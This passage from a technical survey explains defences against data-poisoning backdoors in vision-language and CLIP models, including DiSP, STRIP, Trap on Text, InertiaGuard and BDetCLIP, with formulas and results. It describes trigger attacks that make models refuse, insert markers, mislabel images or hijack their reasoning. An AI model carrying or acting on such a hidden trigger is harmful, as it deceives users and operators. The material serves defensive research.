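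| Text | F1 18.9, ASR 89.4 | F1 65.4, ASR 48.3 | F1 87.3, ASR 16.0 | F1 86.6, ASR 14.0 |
| Dual | F1 22.7, ASR 87.0 | F1 64.2, ASR 50.4 | F1 82.9, ASR 14.2 | F1 83.6, ASR 19.0 |

A five-token window worked far better than a one-token window, and extending it to seven made little difference. Huang and colleagues needed a longer window for attacks that delayed the target phrase by five or seven tokens, which fits the idea that a detector must cover the part of the reply that the trigger controls.

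They conclude that single readings are inadequate, but this holds only for the readings they used. EVO-Detect averages across attention heads and uses only the last layer. CleanSight measures each head separately in the middle layers, and it detects the same kinds of image trigger almost perfectly from a single point in the reply. Observing several tokens may therefore compensate for a weak measurement at each one. A fairer test would track CleanSight's ratios over the same five tokens, ideally on TrojVLM, which Huang and colleagues did not include.

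Other parts of EVO-Detect mattered about as much as the number of tokens. In a separate run, attention alone over five tokens had an average F1 of 42.3%, and word probabilities alone had 41.4%. Combining them raised this to 68.2%, and adding control examples, which teach the detector what harmless oddities look like, raised it to 88.9%. Neither CleanSight nor PurMM learns this. CleanSight's clean examples show the normal range, but they don't have to include strange images.

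Across four datasets and two models, the average attack success rate after filtering and retraining was 2.2% for image triggers, 4.1% for text triggers and 5.2% for dual triggers. TCAP, which examines attention only at the first output token, averaged 36.0%, 43.4% and 71.8%. The text-trigger results matter most when comparing with CleanSight and PurMM, which remove only visual tokens and so can't remove a trigger in the question.

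## How does masking help clean models that generate text by filling in blanks?

The VLMs tested so far write their answers one token at a time, from left to right. Some newer VLMs use a masked diffusion language model, which starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiSP (Diffusion Self-Purification), which uses the same kind of blank to hide parts of the image from a backdoored model. The model then mostly gives normal answers, and DiSP retrains it on those answers to remove the backdoor.

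### How these models write an answer

Wan and colleagues tested DiSP on LLaDA-V and LaViDa, which both have the usual vision encoder, connector and language model. LLaDA-V (You, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-layer connector to join a vision encoder to LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. LaViDa (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025) can use the same language model. It encodes each image whole and in four quarters, then averages neighbouring features, which leaves 980 visual tokens.

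Training starts from a correct answer *r*₀. The training procedure picks a masking level *t* between 0 and 1 and replaces each token of the answer with a special mask token with probability *t*. The model sees the image *x*, the question *q* and the partly masked answer *r*ₜ, and learns to predict the hidden tokens:

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,r_t^i=\text{mask}}\log p\left(r_0^i\mid x,q,r_t\right)\right]$$

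The factor 1/*t* compensates for the number of hidden tokens. At *t* = 0.25, only about a quarter of the answer contributes to the sum, so each hidden token counts four times as much as it would at *t* = 1.

To answer a new question, the model starts with a fixed number of mask tokens. At each step it predicts a token for every mask at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. LLaDA-V mostly keeps the predictions with the highest probability. With 32 positions and four equal steps, for example, it keeps eight new tokens per step, in any order.

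This process has little in common with the diffusion purification of images, which adds random noise to pixels and then rebuilds the picture. A masked diffusion language model replaces words with mask tokens and never produces an image. DiSP replaces some visual tokens with mask tokens, but the model leaves these masked while it writes the answer.

### Why the model can work with missing visual tokens

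Wan and colleagues attribute this ability to training, which teaches the model to work with partly masked input, though this is only partly true for images. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that pre-training on text masks tokens throughout the sequence, so the language model learns to cope with gaps anywhere. But when You and colleagues trained LLaDA-V on images, they masked only the answer and left the image and question intact. LaViDa was trained the same way. Neither model was trained to answer with parts of the image missing, so any tolerance of masked visual tokens must carry over from text pre-training.

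Other experiments suggest that this tolerance is limited. In *A Comprehensive Study on Visual Token Redundancy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied five methods for reducing visual tokens to LLaDA-V. When the methods kept half of the tokens at the first step, the model retained between 74% and 91% of its average score on eight benchmarks. Scores on questions about charts fell most, from 77.7 to between 15.6 and 64.8. Diffusion models lost more than left-to-right models, probably because their answer tokens attend much more strongly to the image. Short answers were especially vulnerable because the model often settles them in the first step or two and then has little chance to correct a mistake.

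The damage to ordinary answers depends on which tokens are removed and when. In *RedVTP*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) let LLaDA-V see the whole image for one step, then removed the half of the visual tokens that received the least attention from the unfinished answer. Average accuracy fell by only 0.26%. DiSP, by contrast, removes the most influential tokens before the first step, so its masks should do more damage.

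### What DiSP does

DiSP assumes that an attacker has poisoned the training data and that the defender controls the training. The defender has the whole dataset but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, and needs no separate clean data. The method has five steps:

1. The defender fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, which plants the backdoor.
2. For each training example, DiSP gives the model the image, the question and a fully masked answer. It then estimates how much masking each visual token would change the model's first predictions.
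3. DiSP replaces the visual tokens with the highest scores, such as the top 30%, with the language model's own mask token.
4. The backdoored model writes a new answer from this masked input, and the new answer replaces the one in the dataset. The image in the dataset remains unmasked and keeps its trigger, if it has one.
5. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on the rewritten dataset.

DiSP rewrites every answer, so it never has to decide which examples are poisoned. Most data filters, including BYE, depend on that decision.

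DiSP uses masking during inference only to diagnose the backdoor and relabel the data. It then retrains the model, which requires the full training set, and the retrained model processes every image unmasked. Someone who downloads a backdoored model without its training data therefore can't use DiSP, but could use CleanSight or PurMM if the model generates text from left to right.

### Where the score comes from

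DiSP scores a visual token by estimating the KL divergence between the model's first predictions with and without that token. Take one position in the answer, where the model gives word *k* the probability *p*ₖ. Masking a visual token changes the logits, the raw scores before the softmax, by δₖ. The new probabilities are

$$p'_k=\frac{p_k\,e^{\delta_k}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta_j}}$$

Substituting them into the definition of the divergence gives

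$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{p'_k}=\log\sum_k p_k\,e^{\delta_k}-\sum_k p_k\,\delta_k$$

For small changes, *e*^δ is approximately 1 + δ + δ²/2. The terms in δ cancel, and the terms in δ² leave

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac12\left[\sum_k p_k\,\delta_k^2-\Bigl(\sum_k p_k\,\delta_k\Bigr)^2\right]=\frac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. The bracketed expression is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the words' probabilities. If masking a token raises every logit equally, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the softmax probabilities don't change.

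Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and masking raises the first word's logit by 1. The approximation gives ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045. The exact value is log(0.9*e* + 0.1) − 0.9, or about 0.035.

DiSP also needs to know how a visual token affects the logits. Let Δ*e*ᵢ be the difference between the vector of visual token *i* and that of the mask token. The Jacobian *J*ᵢ contains the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the visual token's vector, so the change in the logits is approximately *J*ᵢΔ*e*ᵢ. Its sign doesn't matter because the formula squares it. The score is then

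$$s_i=\frac12\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F\,J_i\,\Delta e_i$$

with the contributions from all answer positions added together.

### Estimating the score without the full matrices

The full Jacobian is too large to compute. If the answer has 32 positions and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, there are 3.2 million logits. LaViDa's 980 visual tokens contain about 4 million numbers if each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the Jacobian would have about 13 trillion entries.

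DiSP avoids this with a Hutchinson estimate, which uses random vectors to estimate a quantity that involves a large matrix. It draws a random vector *u* whose covariance is *F*, so that the average of *uu*ᵀ is *F*. It multiplies each logit by the matching entry of *u*, adds up the results and computes the gradient of this single number with respect to the visual tokens. One backward pass through the language model gives the gradient *g*ᵢ for every visual token at once. Because *g*ᵢ equals *J*ᵢᵀ*u*, the average of (*g*ᵢ·Δ*e*ᵢ)² is exactly twice the score, and DiSP estimates it from *m* random vectors:

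$$\hat s_i=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(g_i^{(j)}\cdot\Delta e_i\right)^2$$

In the two-word example, *u* has the form (*a*, −*a*), where *a* is a random number with mean 0 and variance 0.09. Multiplying *u* by the logit change (1, 0) gives *a*. A draw of *a* = 0.2 produces an estimate of 0.02, and a draw of *a* = 0.4 produces 0.08. Over many draws, the average estimate approaches 0.045, the value from the formula.

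The estimate is noisy when *m* is small. With ten random vectors, its typical error is about 45% of the true score. This error matters little if the trigger's tokens score many times higher than the rest, since DiSP only needs to rank the tokens. To save computation, DiSP also uses only the highest logits at each position.

### How good is the approximation?

The derivation assumes a small change, but replacing a visual token's whole vector can change the predictions greatly. The error is worst when the model is nearly certain of its answer, as a backdoored model often is when it sees the trigger. Suppose the attacker's word has a probability of 0.999 and there is only one alternative. If masking a visual token lowers that word's logit by 10, the exact divergence is 3.13, but the approximation gives 0.05. The approximation is too low because it uses the sensitivity at the starting point,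 where small changes in the logits barely affect the probabilities.

If the underestimate is greater for some visual tokens than for others, it may change their ranking and cause DiSP to mask the wrong ones. Wan and colleagues show that their masks work, but they do not compare the approximate ranking with an exact one.

UNMASK, Wang and colleagues' defence against triggers in text, avoids the approximation. It masks each token of the prompt in turn and measures how much the first predictions change, using the exact KL divergence averaged over the five answer positions that change most. This requires one extra input per token, which is manageable for the prompts of 24 to 128 tokens in one of their tests. Doing the same for an image in LaViDa would require 980 extra inputs.

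UNMASK also shows that a token's influence is not enough to identify a trigger, because ordinary words can strongly affect an answer too. In one setting, influence alone separated triggered from clean prompts no better than chance (AUROC 0.503). UNMASK therefore multiplies influence by a measure of how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the token, which raised the AUROC above 0.98. DiSP uses influence alone, but this is less of a problem because it masks a large share of every image and doesn't have to tell triggers from important objects.

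### Why the first step is informative

Both methods look only at the model's predictions before it has written anything. Wan and colleagues reason that a backdoored model should strongly favour the attacker's answer from the start. Wang and colleagues support this with a proof. Let *Y* be the complete answer, *P* its distribution given the full prompt, and *Q* its distribution when one token of the prompt is masked. If *Z*ₜ is the partly revealed answer, the expected difference that the prompt token still makes to *Y* is

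$$\Delta_t=\mathrm{KL}(P_Y\,\|\,Q_Y)-\mathrm{KL}(P_{Z_t}\,\|\,Q_{Z_t})$$

At the start, *Z*ₜ is blank and the second term is zero, so the whole difference remains. As the model fills in words, they carry more and more of that difference. For example, once the model has written half of a malicious command, it can complete the rest without the trigger.

The proof concerns the answer as a whole, while UNMASK and DiSP measure changes at separate positions, and these changes can grow after the first step. In practice, Wang and colleagues found that the trigger's influence peaked within the first eight of 128 steps for 86% to 99% of prompts, depending on the backdoor. By step 16, the influence had fallen to between 2% and 7% of its initial value.

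### What masking does to a backdoored model

Wan and colleagues planted three backdoors in LLaDA-V and measured the effect of masking before any repair. The first made the model refuse to answer, the second made it start its reply with a fixed marker, and the third made it describe dogs as boats. As they masked more of the high-scoring visual tokens, the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply for all three. With 45% of the tokens masked, the models kept 89% to 91% of their score on MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects.

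These models scored between 47% and 50% on MMMU without masking, so the loss was about five percentage points. The masking curves cover only MMMU, and some questions depend much more on the image. When Li, Yang and colleagues removed all of LLaDA-V's visual tokens partway through the language model, its score fell from 89.8 to 72.9 on science questions and from 77.7 to 4.2 on chart questions. Masking 45% of the most influential tokens could therefore lower scores on chart questions far more than on MMMU.

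Heavy masking can also cause refusals by itself. In the refusal attack, the ASR rose slightly at very high masking ratios, such as 75%. With so little of the image left, the model may decline to answer even without a trigger, and any refusal counts as a successful attack. These refusals would also enter the rewritten dataset and teach the model to refuse.

The masking ratio must therefore be high enough to stop the trigger but low enough to leave a recognisable scene. Wan and colleagues used 30% for LLaDA-V and 50% for LaViDa. A real defender would find the ratio harder to choose, because they could measure how much masking damages clean answers but couldn't measure how it changes the ASR without knowing the trigger.

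### Results after retraining

The main tests used 1,000 image descriptions for the refusal and insertion attacks, and 500 pictures of dogs for the wrong-description attack. The trigger was a black square of 20 × 20 pixels, in a corner for LLaDA-V and in the centre for LaViDa. Wan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data, except for the dog-to-boat attack on LaViDa, which needed 40% to work reliably. They trained only the connector, and the repair took about a tenth as many passes through the data as the attack.

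The table shows the ASR on triggered images, in per cent. "Perfect filtering" removes every poisoned example before retraining.

| Defence | LLaDA-V, refusal | LLaDA-V, insertion | LLaDA-V, dog to boat | LaViDa, refusal | LaViDa, insertion | LaViDa, dog to boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 90.0 |
| Drop 20% of the data at random | 100 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
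| Remove the smallest 30% of weights | 82.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 90.0 | 83.0 | 92.0 |
| Perfect filtering | 95.0 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 59.5 | 0 | 26.0 |
| DiSP | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Each test used 200 triggered images, so 0.5% is one successful attack. DiSP also preserved the models' general abilities. LLaDA-V's MMMU score changed by at most one point, and its average over six benchmarks changed by −0.12 to +0.25 points. LaViDa's MMMU score stayed the same or rose by up to 1.9 points.

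DiSP worked equally well against three other triggers for the insertion attack on LLaDA-V. The ASR fell from 98.5% to zero for a patch of random noise, from 95% to zero for patches in all four corners, and from 93% to 0.5% for an overlay across the whole image. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about DiSP.

The overlay result is surprising because a mask over 30% of the visual tokens leaves most of the overlay visible. The backdoor may depend on a few tokens that carry the overlay's strongest features. Or masking may have stopped the backdoor in only some of the images, and retraining on those corrected answers was enough. A masking curve for the overlay would help show which explanation is right, but Wan and colleagues plotted curves only for the three main attacks.

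DiSP kept the ASR below 3% when between 10% and 50% of the data was poisoned. Wan and colleagues suggest that extra poisoned examples help the repair, because each one becomes a triggered image with a normal answer. By the same reasoning, DiSP might work less well at low poisoning rates. If 1% of 1,000 examples were poisoned, it would have only ten triggered images to learn from, and other attacks on VLMs have succeeded at a 1% rate.

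### Why random masking fails

Wan and colleagues repeated the procedure without masking and with randomly chosen masks. In both variants, the attack success rate stayed at 88% or more for every attack, while DiSP reduced it to 1% or less.

Without masking, the trigger makes the backdoored model generate the attacker's answer again, so the "purified" dataset is still poisoned. Random masking usually fails too, because it leaves part of the trigger visible. If the trigger affected only four visual tokens, a random 30% mask would hide all four in fewer than 1% of images. The trigger probably affects more tokens than that, which may also be why backdoors survived random masking in the CleanSight tests.

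### Why perfect filtering did worse

Removing every poisoned example works less well than relabelling them. On LLaDA-V, removal left the attack success rate (ASR) between 74.5% and 95%, probably because retraining started from the backdoored model. Data without triggers doesn't train that model to change its response to them, so the backdoor fades only if other changes to the connector happen to disrupt it. DiSP keeps the triggered images and pairs them with normal answers, which directly trains the model to ignore the trigger.

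UNMASK provides independent evidence for this. After finding a trigger word, it inserts the word into 512 clean prompts and trains the model to make the same predictions as it does without the word. This cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1% across 40 backdoored models. Wang and colleagues also note that fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoors intact in the two studies that introduced these attacks.

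However, the filtering result applies only to repairing a model that already has a backdoor, so the comparison doesn't show that relabelling is better than filtering in general. A defender who follows DiSP's first step has the model from before the poisoned fine-tuning. With a perfectly filtered dataset, that defender could discard the backdoored connector and start again from the original. In the same tests, the clean model, which Wan and colleagues fine-tuned only on clean data, had an ASR of zero. DiSP's advantage is that it needs no filter, and real filters miss some poisoned examples.

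### What the rewritten answers may lose

A repaired model can have a low attack success rate and still give wrong answers. In the dog-to-boat attack, for example, calling the dog a cat would not count as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues say that masking restores normal answers, but they do not report accuracy on triggered images. Accuracy matters because DiSP masks the most influential tokens, and in a clean picture of a dog those may well be the ones that show the dog.

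The benchmark scores don't show whether DiSP preserves what a model learned in fine-tuning, because they mostly test abilities the model already had. A brief repair of the connector is unlikely to change those abilities much. The data in these tests also taught the model little that was new, since Wan and colleagues had replaced the original answers with ones written by LLaDA-V itself. The risk would be greater for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on specialist diagnoses. DiSP would replace every diagnosis with the model's own answer to a partly hidden scan, and mistakes in those answers could undo some of what the model had learned.

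## Can changing the question expose a trigger?

When a trigger controls the reply, much of the remaining input no longer affects it. A defender can therefore change another part of the input and check whether the reply changes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) did this for image classifiers by altering the image. Later methods keep the image and alter the text.

### How STRIP tests an image

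STRIP makes *N* copies of a suspicious image and blends each with a different clean image. It then measures how uncertain the classifier is about the blends:

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of classes and *y*ₙ,ᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to class *i* for the *n*-th blend. The part in brackets is the entropy of one prediction. It is 1 bit if two classes have probabilities of 50% each, and 0.08 bits if they have 99% and 1%.

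In one example, Gao and colleagues gave a backdoored classifier images of a handwritten 8, each blended with another digit. Its prediction depended on the other digit when the trigger was absent, but when the image had the trigger, a small square in the corner, it always predicted 7, the attacker's target.

The defender can set the threshold using clean images alone. For one trigger on CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the entropies are normally distributed, about 1% of clean images fall below 0.28, so the defender flags any image below that value. STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images, whose entropies were practically zero. Its worst result at the same false alarm rate was for the square trigger on handwritten digits, where it missed 1.85% of triggered images.

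The formula measures how confident the classifier is, not whether its predictions agree, so a classifier that confidently gave a different label to every blend would also have low entropy. STRIP works because blending usually makes a classifier less certain about clean images.

### Why STRIP needs changing for free text

A classifier produces one set of probabilities per image, but a VLM produces a new set for every token, so the defender has to decide which sets to measure. Replies can also differ in wording but have the same meaning, so counting distinct replies would overstate the variation in meaning.

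*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted STRIP by blending each image with eight others and averaging the entropy of only the first token over the blends. The test models write out their reasoning before they answer. The backdoors let the model start with correct reasoning, then make it switch to the attacker's answer.

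The adapted STRIP worked against only some of these attacks. On two question-answering sets, ScienceQA and A-OKVQA, its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.95 for two versions of ReShift, which disguises the switch as a second thought. For BadToken and another attack, ReWire, it was close to chance, at 0.51 to 0.54. Replacing ReShift's logo trigger with an overlay reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.47.

Blending may not have helped even where STRIP succeeded. In all four ReShift tests on these two datasets, the entropy of the first token without blending was a better detector. These attacks are also hard to detect with a method that uses only the first token, because the attacker's text appears much later. The results don't show how STRIP would perform against a backdoor that replaces the whole reply with a fixed phrase.

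### How Trap on Text works

For text classifiers, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing some words at random, since the trigger would usually survive. Trap on Text applies a similar idea to VLMs with triggers in the image. It replaces every token of the question with a random token from the model's vocabulary and leaves the image unchanged. Rong and colleagues had found that triggers increase the image's share of attention, so they expected the reply to depend less on the question when the image contained a trigger.

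The model answers both the original question and the scrambled one. Call the two replies *a* and *ã*. The first test, textual semantic consistency (TSC), looks for a shared phrase:

$$\mathrm{TSC}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \text{ and } \tilde a \text{ share a phrase of length at least } L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If there is no such phrase, Trap on Text treats the input as clean. Otherwise the input is suspicious, and a second test compares the model's confidence in the two replies. For a reply of *T* tokens, the average entropy is

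$$H(a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\sum_{w}p_t(w)\log p_t(w)\right)$$

where *p*ₜ(*w*) is the probability of vocabulary token *w* at step *t*. The confidence drift gap (CDG) is the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{CDG}=\left|H(a)-H(\tilde a)\right|$$

Trap on Text flags an input if TSC is 1 and CDG is below a threshold τ. A model's confidence should drop when the question turns into nonsense, unless the model is following a trigger.

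In a made-up clean example, *L* is three words and τ is 0.5. Someone asks how many apples are in a picture, and the model replies, "There are three apples on the table." Given the scrambled question, it replies, "A bowl of fruit on the table." The replies share "on the table", so TSC is 1. But the average entropy rises from 0.2 to 1.3, a gap of 1.1, so Trap on Text accepts the input as clean.

Now suppose the same picture contains a trigger. The model replies "I can't answer this question" both times, with average entropies of 0.03 and 0.08. Because the replies are identical and their entropies differ by only 0.05, Trap on Text flags the input.

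### Trap on Text's results

Rong and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. They used the same 10% poisoned data and the same target output, a refusal, as in their comparison of image cleaners. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) without and with Trap on Text, and clean accuracy with it, all in per cent.

| Model and dataset | BadNet ASR | BadNet clean accuracy | Blended ASR | Blended clean accuracy |
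|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 98.66 → 0 | 90.22 | 99.70 → 0 | 89.89 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 91.19 → 0 | 82.08 | 99.77 → 0 | 83.34 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 98.90 → 0.12 | 98.07 | 99.55 → 0 | 98.22 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 94.49 → 0.30 | 96.77 | 100 → 0 | 96.60 |

Trap on Text left clean accuracy unchanged in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 0.01 points in the other, a difference of less than one question in ScienceQA's test set. It therefore blocked practically no correct answers. It may have blocked some wrong ones, which would not lower accuracy, but Rong and colleagues don't report the false positive rate separately.

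The tests may also have been easy for a phrase detector. ScienceQA is multiple-choice, and fine-tuned models often answer such questions with a letter or a few words. Replies that short rarely share a long phrase, whereas the attacker's target was a full sentence. Rong and colleagues do not give the values of *L* or τ, so it is hard to tell how much the short replies helped. Longer answers, like the ones about apples, would share ordinary phrases more often.

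In the ablation, Rong and colleagues used each test alone and compared scores that combined clean accuracy with failed attacks. Only the two tests together scored highly across all models, datasets and attacks. The researchers explain that TSC finds repeated phrases, while CDG catches triggers that produce varied replies with steady confidence.

The second half of this explanation doesn't fit the published decision rule. An input with no shared phrase never reaches the confidence test, so CDG can only clear inputs that TSC has marked as suspicious and cannot catch any that TSC misses. If the code follows that rule, adding CDG to TSC must have helped by reducing false alarms.

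Trap on Text missed more attacks when the training data contained fewer poisoned examples. On ScienceQA, with 1% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 4.77% for BadNet and 1.67% for Blended. At 5%, the figures were 1.38% and 0.98%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher. Rong and colleagues give no undefended ASRs for these lower rates, so the share of working attacks that the detector missed could be higher than these figures. The extra misses may occur because a weakly learned trigger works with a sensible question but fails with random tokens, so the two replies differ as they do for a clean image.

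Trap on Text can flag a reply as untrustworthy but cannot recover the correct answer, whereas CleanSight and PurMM are designed to make the model answer normally. This limitation is easy to overlook in these experiments because the attack was meant to make the model refuse, so the user gets no answer with or without the defence. The flag does alert the operator that something is wrong, which an ordinary-looking refusal would not.

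### What the method assumes

Rong and colleagues describe Trap on Text as suitable for black-box use, where the defender cannot see inside the model. It doesn't need the weights or attention, but the entropy formula in its confidence test requires the probability of every vocabulary token at every step. A provider running the model has these probabilities, but a customer who receives only text could apply only the phrase test.

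The method also needs a second run of the model for each input, and someone has to choose *L* and τ. Rong and colleagues say it needs no clean reference data. But the normal amount of confidence drift probably depends on the model and the task, so an operator would want some ordinary examples to check the threshold.

The most important assumption is that a normal reply depends on the question. This is reasonable for ScienceQA, where the same diagram can support many questions, but less so for captioning, where the instruction may always be "Describe this image." A model fine-tuned on that one instruction could learn to ignore the text and describe every image. If it gave nearly the same confident caption when random tokens replaced the instruction, Trap on Text would flag a clean image.

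Rong and colleagues did not test captioning. On their question-answering data, replacing more of the question made clean replies less certain. Random tokens might have the same effect on a captioning model, but captioning instructions carry so little information that the effect could be much smaller.

EVO-Detect, the training-data filter, offers some indirect evidence because it also tests the model without the question. Huang and colleagues tested it on COCO and Flickr30k captions, and on COCO its scores clearly separated clean from poisoned examples. EVO-Detect can account for tasks in which the question has little influence because it has clean examples to compare against, which Trap on Text lacks. It also uses attention, so its success doesn't show that changing the question alone would be enough.

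Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. A fixed refusal is easy to recognise when it appears in the answers to both the real and scrambled questions. An attack that makes the model call a dog a boat might produce answers that don't share a phrase long enough to match. Rong and colleagues' main tests do not include this kind of attack.

### Probing a model while it reasons

With models that reason before answering, a defender can also ask for the answer early. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, InertiaGuard, a detector by Zhang, Wei and colleagues, adds a short cue that makes the model choose an answer immediately, and records the probability of each option. These probabilities show when the model's preferred answer changes.

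Honest reasoning can change the answer too, so InertiaGuard compares the size of the change with the model's uncertainty while writing the sentences in between:

$$\mathrm{BI}(i,j)=\sum_{t\in(i,j]}H_t-\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,p_i)$$

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the answer probabilities after sentences *i* and *j*, and *H*ₜ is the entropy of each token between them. Zhang, Wei and colleagues call the result belief inertia. They found that genuine reversals usually involve uncertain wording, while a backdoored model can write with little uncertainty when it produces the reversal it was trained to make.

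Suppose the probabilities of two answers change from 95% and 5% to 5% and 95%. The KL divergence is about 2.65. If the entropies of the tokens in between add up to 6, belief inertia is 3.35. If they add up to only 0.4, it is −2.25, which is much more suspicious.

InertiaGuard also replaces the image with a black frame to find which tokens depend on the image, and ignores stretches of reasoning that contain no such tokens. It takes the lowest belief inertia in the remaining stretches and compares it with a threshold set using 50 clean examples. Its average AUROC was 0.993 on the two datasets that the attackers had used for training and 0.979 on two others. In the same tests, the AUROC of CleanSight's detector ranged from 0.16 to 0.70. CleanSight measures attention before the model starts writing, when the later change of answer may not be detectable yet.

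The main tests used multiple-choice questions, where the options are known in advance. For open-ended questions, the researchers had to collect candidate answers from the model's own reasoning. InertiaGuard still separated most attacks from clean reasoning, but it caught fewer of them at a low false positive rate. Zhang, Wei and colleagues did not compare it with Trap on Text.

### Changing the descriptions in CLIP

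CLIP has no question to change, because it matches images with text rather than writing replies. It converts an image and a piece of text into vectors and measures the angle between them. To classify a photograph, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the closest. In a backdoored CLIP, a trigger moves the image's vector towards the vector of the phrase for the class the attacker chose.

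Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, found that changing the class descriptions affects the model's response to triggered images less than its response to clean ones. Their method uses GPT-4 to write two kinds of text for each class. One describes the class's appearance or behaviour in several sentences, such as a goldfish's colour and fins. The other is the usual phrase followed by an unrelated sentence of at most ten words.

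BDetCLIP then compares the image with both kinds of text and adds up the differences over all classes:

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{j}\left[\cos\bigl(v(x),\bar s_j\bigr)-\cos\bigl(v(x),r_j\bigr)\right]$$

Here *v*(*x*) is the image's vector, *s̄*ⱼ is the average vector of the descriptions for class *j*, and *r*ⱼ is the vector of the text with the unrelated sentence. The cosine is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. BDetCLIP flags images with a low Ω.

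For example, suppose there are two classes. A clean image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.18 to the accurate descriptions, and 0.22 and 0.16 to the texts with unrelated sentences. Its score is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. A triggered image has similarities of 0.21 and 0.19 to the accurate descriptions, and 0.20 and 0.18 to the texts with unrelated sentences, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A threshold of 0.05 would separate the two images. In practice, Niu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to the lowest score in a small set of clean images.

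The formula is simpler than it looks. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. With hats marking the scaled vectors,

$$\Omega(x)=\hat v(x)\cdot\sum_j\left(\hat s_j-\hat r_j\right)$$

The sum is the same for every image, so the defender can calculate it once. BDetCLIP in effect measures how far each image points in one fixed direction, away from the unrelated text and towards the descriptions. Calculating the sum only once also makes BDetCLIP fast. It processed 50,000 images in about three minutes, while STRIP took more than four hours.

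Niu and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning CLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Each row of the table shows the AUROC on ImageNet for a different target class, averaged over four attacks. TeCo is an older detector that checks how predictions change when it corrupts the image.

| Target class | STRIP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.421 | 0.945 | 0.964 |
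| Banana | 0.459 | 0.890 | 0.946 |
| Basketball | 0.437 | 0.881 | 0.975 |

STRIP's averages are below chance because of the overlays. Its AUROC for the Blended attack was between 0.11 and 0.27, so it usually rated triggered images less suspicious than clean ones. In Gao and colleagues' test, however, STRIP detected a Hello Kitty overlay on CIFAR-10 without error. Its success with an overlay on one classifier is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another model.

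BDetCLIP's results depend on the wording of its texts. In a separate test on the "ant" backdoors, raising the limit on the unrelated sentence from 10 words to 30 lowered the average AUROC from 0.950 to 0.862, and the AUROC for Blended alone from 0.887 to 0.644. Niu and colleagues explain that a long unrelated sentence obscures the class name, so changing the text affects even a triggered image's score.

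BDetCLIP was also weaker against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, with an AUROC of 0.694 compared with 0.794 for STRIP. Fine-tuning the model with the repair method CleanCLIP raised BDetCLIP's AUROC to 0.909. CleanCLIP alone left the ASR at 90.2%, so it made the attack easier to detect but did not remove it.

Changing the text did not reliably stop the backdoors. When Niu and colleagues classified images with the usual phrases, the attacks on the "ant" and "basketball" classes succeeded at least 97% of the time. With the detailed descriptions, the attacks still succeeded between 75% and 96% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from about 54% to 48%.

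A later detector, presented in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), compares an image with several rewordings of its predicted caption, and it outperformed existing detectors. The paper found that a clean image matches the rewordings as well as the caption itself, whereas a triggered image is close to the attacker's caption but far from its rewordings. This fits the lower ASRs in Niu and colleagues' tests, since a backdoor tied to one phrase should weaken when the phrase changes.

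Both CLIP detectors need CLIP's text encoder as well as its vision encoder, but LLaVA uses only the vision encoder. An attack that alters only LLaVA's connector leaves the vision encoder clean, so the detectors would find nothing unusual in its features. They are more relevant when the attacker has poisoned the shared CLIP encoder.

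## Do these defences work for models that control robots?

Researchers have adapted token-level defences to robots. In tests with small visual triggers, these defences usually let the robots complete their tasks despite the attack. Other attacks are harder to stop. In a separate test, the detector from TrustVLA, one of these defences, missed most attacks that redirected the robot to a different goal.

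### What changes when the output is a movement

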